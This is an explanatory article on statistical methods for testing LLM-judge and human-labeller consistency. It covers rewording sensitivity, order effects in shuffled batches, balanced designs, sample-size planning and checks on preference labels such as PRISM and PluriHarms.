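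When judgements are repeated in both contexts, the excess for a yes-or-no verdict is the square of the change in probability, here (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09. A change of 10 points therefore produces an excess of only 1 point. The difference in acceptance rates shows the direction of the change (−30 points in the example), which the excess does not, but opposite shifts on different answers can cancel out. This partly happened when past approvals made Claude Opus 5.5 more lenient on some requests and stricter on others. It is best to report both figures.

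Lukassen and colleagues tested whether an excess could be due to chance. If the context has no effect, any of an item's verdicts could equally well count as the repeat. They therefore reassigned these roles at random within each item 10,000 times and counted how often the resulting excess was at least as large as the observed one. They called an excess a bias only if its 95% interval also lay entirely above 5 points.

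### Rewording measured against self-agreement

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, applied the same subtraction to the wording of the instructions. Their 880 items come from existing datasets with human labels. Each judge evaluated an item under two wordings that ask for the same thing, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and also saw the same wording again. They compared agreement across wordings with the judge's agreement with itself. The table pools up to 24 of the 25 judges for each task:

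| Task | Agreement lost through rewording (percentage points) | Clearly more than 2 points? |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 | yes |
| Say whether a statement is correct | 5.7 | yes |
| Pick the better of two responses | 4.5 | not established |
| Pick the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 | not established |

Any two wordings that lead to even slightly different probabilities produce a positive excess, so some loss is inevitable and only its size matters. Bellibatlu and colleagues set the 2-point threshold after seeing the first judge's results, so it is a reasonable standard but not a prediction.

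Much of the loss on coherence comes from the scale. With five possible ratings, a small change of opinion is more likely to cross a boundary, and most disagreements were moves of one point. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "4 or 5" and "3 or lower", the loss fell to 7.4 points, still the largest of the four. This doesn't show that a binary question makes the judge's opinion steadier, since a coarse scale may just fail to record small shifts.

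A judge that often contradicts itself can look less sensitive to wording than it is. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the coherence of summaries through a direct connection, it agreed with itself 99.8% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 79.2% when it changed. When it rated the same summaries in batches of 50 inside an agent program, those rates were 68.4% and 56.0%. The drop in agreement from changing the wording was therefore smaller, at 12.4 points instead of 20.6, even though the judge was less consistent in both cases.

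The squared formula explains how this can happen. Suppose rewording raises the probability of "yes" from 40% to 60%. A judge that always gives its most likely verdict flips every time, so its excess is 100%. A judge that samples its verdict from those probabilities has an excess of (0.2)², or 4%. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results where self-agreement is below 90%, which excluded 11 of 98 combinations of judge and task. This rule raises the pooled loss on coherence from 15.8 to 18.1 points, but the conclusions are the same with or without it.

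The main uncertainty is whether the wordings are equivalent. The researchers used a program to check that both wordings ask for the same kind of answer in the same direction, but nobody independently judged whether the instructions in each of the 40 pairs mean the same thing. If they don't, a judge can correctly give a different verdict under each wording.

### An index for ratings

Ratings allow a finer measure than counting flips. If the developer knows the quality of each answer and of its companions, a regression can separate their effects:

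rating = a + b · (own quality) + c · (mean quality of the companions)

κ = −c / b

The index κ is an illustration, not an established measure. The formula is equivalent to a + b · (own quality − κ · companions' mean), so κ is the fraction of the companions' mean quality that the evaluator subtracts before rating the answer. The rating is absolute when κ is 0 and fully relative when κ is 1, where only the answer's lead over its companions counts. When κ is below 0, the rating moves towards the companions, which is assimilation.

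If raising the companions' quality by 2 points lowers the rating by 0.6, then c = −0.3. If the rating also rises by 0.8 for each point of the answer's own quality, then b = 0.8 and κ = 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. In this example, improving the companions by 1 point lowers the answer's rating as much as reducing its own quality by 0.375 points. When the reference point is a number the evaluator can see, the anchoring index is a similar measure.

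The formula assumes linear relationships, so it fails when many ratings are at the top of the scale. It also uses only the companions' mean, but range–frequency theory predicts that their spread and ranks matter too.

"Own quality" must be measured separately from the experiment's ratings, because the companions already affect those ratings. A developer can plant a known number of errors in good answers, use grades from experts who had time to check each answer, or have a separate panel rate each answer against a detailed description of the scale. Ratings from another LLM judge are a risky substitute. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, judges gave answers known to be correct a 4 or 5 out of 5 only 73.3% of the time, compared with 97.5% when the prompt included the correct answer.

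Errors in the quality measure make the evaluator's judgements look more relative than they are. If 20% of the variance in measured quality is error, b falls from 0.8 to 0.64. The value of c changes little when the two sets of companions are far apart in quality, so κ rises from 0.375 to 0.47.

Comparisons alone aren't enough to estimate κ, even with perfect measures of quality. If both answers in a pair have the same companions, the companions' effect cancels out. If each answer is the other's only companion, A's lead over B is (b − c) times their difference in quality. With b = 0.8 and c = −0.3, the multiplier is 1.1. An evaluator with b = 1.1 and c = 0 has the same multiplier and would make the same choices, but its κ is 0.

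### How many answers

The number of answers the experiment needs depends on how much the shift varies from one answer to the next. With 200 answers and a standard deviation of 0.8 points in the shift, the standard error of the average shift is 0.8 / √200, or 0.057 points. A two-sided test at the 5% level then has an 80% chance of detecting a true average shift of about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84), or 0.16 points. Detecting a shift half as large with the same probability takes four times as many answers.

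A planner who has no estimate of the shift's standard deviation, 0.8 here, can calculate it from the ratings' standard deviation and their correlation between contexts. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 in each context and a correlation of 0.68 between contexts, the variance of the shift is 2 × (1 − 0.68) = 0.64, and its square root is 0.8. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that planners can easily lose the factor of 2 by applying the correlation to the variance of a single condition. In its example, which needs 1,028 items, three of five common tools give half that number when users make this mistake.

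Repeated calls are a poor substitute for more answers. Suppose half of the variance of 0.64 reflects real differences between answers in how far their ratings shift, and half is noise from single ratings. More ratings per answer reduce only the noise:

| Answers | Ratings per context | Total ratings | Standard error | Detectable shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 400 | 0.057 | 0.16 |
| 200 | 2 | 800 | 0.049 | 0.14 |
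| 20 | 10 | 400 | 0.133 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 0.127 | 0.35 |

An experiment with 20 answers can detect only large shifts, even with 40,000 ratings. The ratings measure the shifts for those 20 answers very precisely but don't show what happens to other answers. The experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues had this weakness because it used 20 texts.

The best balance between adding questions and repeating runs depends on how much noise each source contributes. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, random variation between runs usually adds more uncertainty than the choice of questions. In one comparison on a programming benchmark, the standard error from the questions was about a sixth of that from the runs. Once such a test has enough questions, repeating the runs is worthwhile.

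Collecting more answers or repeats with the same judges and prompt can't show whether the result holds for other judges or prompts. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) notes that the effects of a particular prompt and model stay the same from run to run, so averaging over runs can't remove them. Judges from one developer also tend to share habits. When Bellibatlu and colleagues accounted for this, the standard errors for their pooled results grew by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, and two of the four tasks no longer clearly exceeded the threshold.

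### Shuffled batches

Sometimes a judge has to see many items in one conversation. Tianxi Li and Jie Ding studied this case in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash review the same 30 research proposals in 200 batches each, with all 30 in a new random order every time. The judges accepted or rejected the proposals one after another, giving 6,000 verdicts per judge.

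Gemini's acceptance rate was 73.0% after a rejection and 66.6% after an acceptance, a difference of 6.4 points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9).

Some of the gap may arise because each proposal appears only once per batch. After the judge accepts a strong proposal, the next one comes from the 29 others, which are slightly weaker on average. This could produce a gap of at most 1/29, or 3.4 points, if Gemini always gave the same proposal the same verdict. The whole interval is above that, so some contrast remains.

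Li and Ding avoid the problem with a model that estimates each proposal's quality θ along with the effects of the sequence:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ + C)))

C = β (if the judge accepted the previous proposal) + γ (if the proposal is first in the batch) + u

Here u is the judge's leniency, which varies randomly from batch to batch. For Gemini, β and γ are both about −0.53. When the judge's leniency is average, a proposal with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of acceptance if it follows a rejection, and a 62% chance if it follows an acceptance or comes first in the batch.

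For the other two judges, the model had to go back further, to the last three verdicts. Accepting one proposal made both judges less likely to accept the next. Haiku had the strongest effects, with β at −1.06 for the last verdict and γ at +1.88. In a simulation with these two values and six equally good proposals, the judge accepts the first proposal 91% of the time and the second 42% of the time.

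To check the models, Li and Ding collected 100 new batches and compared them with simulated ones. Thirty-four of the 36 frequencies, such as how often a rejection follows an acceptance, fell within the 95% prediction intervals. The model therefore describes the sequences well but doesn't show why they occur, because β combines any reaction to the previous verdict with any reaction to the previous proposal.

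### Balanced orders

The usual precaution is to shuffle the items many times and average each item's verdicts. This works for ranking because every item gets nearly the same mix of predecessors and positions, and a better item is more likely to be accepted in any given context, so its average is higher. Li and Ding prove that with enough batches, averaging finds the best item, provided its lead isn't tiny.

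A balanced set of orders can do slightly better than random ones. In a Williams design, every item appears equally often in each position and directly follows every other item equally often. For four answers, these four orders are enough:

- A B D C
- B C A D
- C D B A
- D A C B

In simulations with six items and a judge like Haiku, balanced orders raised the chance of finding the best item by 1 to 3 percentage points (for example, from 48.1% to 51.2% with 18 batches). They made no detectable difference with a judge like Gemini, whose verdicts hardly depended on position. Since balancing requires no extra work, it is worth doing for small sets, and it also works for human evaluators.

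### Why averaging can misjudge groups

Shuffling and averaging can fail when the question is whether one group of items is better than another. Acceptance rates can't exceed 100%, so extra quality adds less and less once an item is already likely to pass. Take two groups with the same average θ of 1:

| Group | θ of its items | Chance of acceptance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 and 1 | 73% and 73% | 73% |
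| Mixed | −1 and 3 | 27% and 95% | 61% |

The mixed group looks 12 points worse, and adding batches makes this figure more precise without correcting it. Li and Ding ran simulations comparing 15 items of varied quality with 15 of nearly equal quality and the same average. A test of the average acceptance rates wrongly found a difference in 18% of simulations with 30 batches and in 55% with 150. A standard test based on their model kept the rate of false findings close to the intended 5%.

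This problem arises even though the table involves no order effect. Whether it is an error depends on what the developer wants to know. If the developer wants to know how many answers from each system will pass the judge, the acceptance rates of 73% and 61% are correct. The model instead estimates average quality on the log-odds scale, where a rise from 95% to 99% is larger than a rise from 50% to 80%.

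Li and Ding also tried both methods on real data. Two statistical techniques had each found 15 distinctive links between terms in statistics papers, and an earlier human evaluation had judged the links from one technique more meaningful. The three judges marked every link as meaningful or not in 160 shuffled batches:

| Judge | Average rates | Li and Ding's model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | agrees with the humans | agrees with the humans |
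| Claude Haiku 4.5 | no clear difference | agrees with the humans |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | contradicts the humans | no clear difference |

The model did better, although the benchmark is weak. The human evaluation comes from the paper in which Li and others introduced the winning technique. Gemini also gave the same verdict every time on 60% of the links. For those links, the data show only that θ is very high or very low, so the estimate depends heavily on an assumption in the fitting procedure.

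### Testing human labels

People's labels need the same checks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should find out whether a label reflects a preference at all before they decide how to combine labels. They propose four tests of consistency:

- over time, when the same person judges the same item again
- across wordings that mean the same
- across the order in which the answers appear
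- across related items, where a person's verdicts should express a coherent position

They applied the first test to PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. In 44 cases, a person gave the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, ratings at least 15 points apart. One person rated "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three separate occasions. For the second test they used *PluriHarms* (2026), in which Americans rated how harmful prompts were. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings by the same person differed by more than 30 points.

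One person gave a rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and a rating of 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power while suppressing its automatic shutdown. Both requests are dangerous, but the second can sound like a question about efficiency to someone who doesn't know reactors. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, so some of these differences in ratings may be due to real differences in meaning.

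The most striking result concerns majority labels. Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for each person:

ratio = variance of the person's ratings within a harm theme / variance expected for random prompts rated by the same person

A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings of prompts on one topic, such as self-harm, vary as much as their ratings of unrelated prompts. People with below-median ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the others. The paper reports that removing the most inconsistent people flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts.

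That figure is hard to reconcile with the appendix, which describes repeated draws of five people per prompt. Compared with draws from everyone, 17 verdicts flipped when the five came from the more consistent half and 11 when they came from the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 flips are 11%, and only the sum of the two counts comes close to 18.6%. Verdicts from five people also vary by chance, and the researchers don't report how many would flip after removing a random half.

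The ratio is also a questionable measure of inconsistency, because prompts on one theme can differ greatly in harm. A careful person might rate a question about preventing self-harm at 5 and a request for methods at 95, and would be scored as inconsistent. Someone who rates everything about self-harm at 90 would be scored as very consistent. The filter may therefore remove people who distinguish between prompts and keep those who react to the topic, which would also help explain why the remaining ratings are harsher. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether such filtering improves a reward model.

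Repeating items is a more direct test. They recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in another session. In their example, this adds $250 to a labelling budget of $5,000. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to spot someone who clicks at random but too few to make fine distinctions. If a person's true self-agreement is 80%, the standard error with 20 repeats is 9 points, so their measured self-agreement could easily be 70% or 90%. Pooled over many people, the repeats give a good estimate of the noise floor.

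### Does inconsistency mean there is no preference?

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 PRISM cases as "non-attitudes", answers from people who have no opinion but give one because the form requires it. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random over time. Ghafouri and colleagues classified another 14 cases as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One person rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

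A common reply is that variable choices can still express a preference. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley–Terry model represents as a gap of 1.1 points. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, but object that the Bradley–Terry model also scores pure guesses and reactions to the wording, which a language model shouldn't learn. Inattention could also explain the variation, although they report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks.

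Repeating both contexts helps to separate some of these cases. Consider three evaluators who accept or reject the same answers after poor and after excellent ones:

| Evaluator | Flips within a context | Flips across contexts | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always accepts after poor answers and rejects after excellent ones | 0% | 100% | 100 points |
| Ignores the context and always gives the same verdict | 0% | 0% | 0 |

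The second evaluator applies a definite but relative standard. This person would look less consistent than the one who guesses in a test that compared only one verdict from each context. The developer can still learn from the relative verdicts by recording the context, but can learn nothing from the guesses.

We can't tell from the three ratings of the greeting which kind of inconsistency they show. People gave their PRISM ratings during whole conversations, so the same reply may have followed a frustrating exchange once and started a pleasant one another time, which would make the ratings dependent on context. The person may also not have cared how a greeting scored, and could still have stable views on medical advice or politics. High self-agreement on some types of item and low self-agreement on others would support the second explanation.

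Consistency doesn't prove that a label measures the intended quality either. An evaluator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and one who takes it to mean "kind" can each give the same verdicts every time and still disagree with each other. Asking a few evaluators to explain their verdicts might reveal the misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "unsure" option so that people who have no view don't have to invent a rating.
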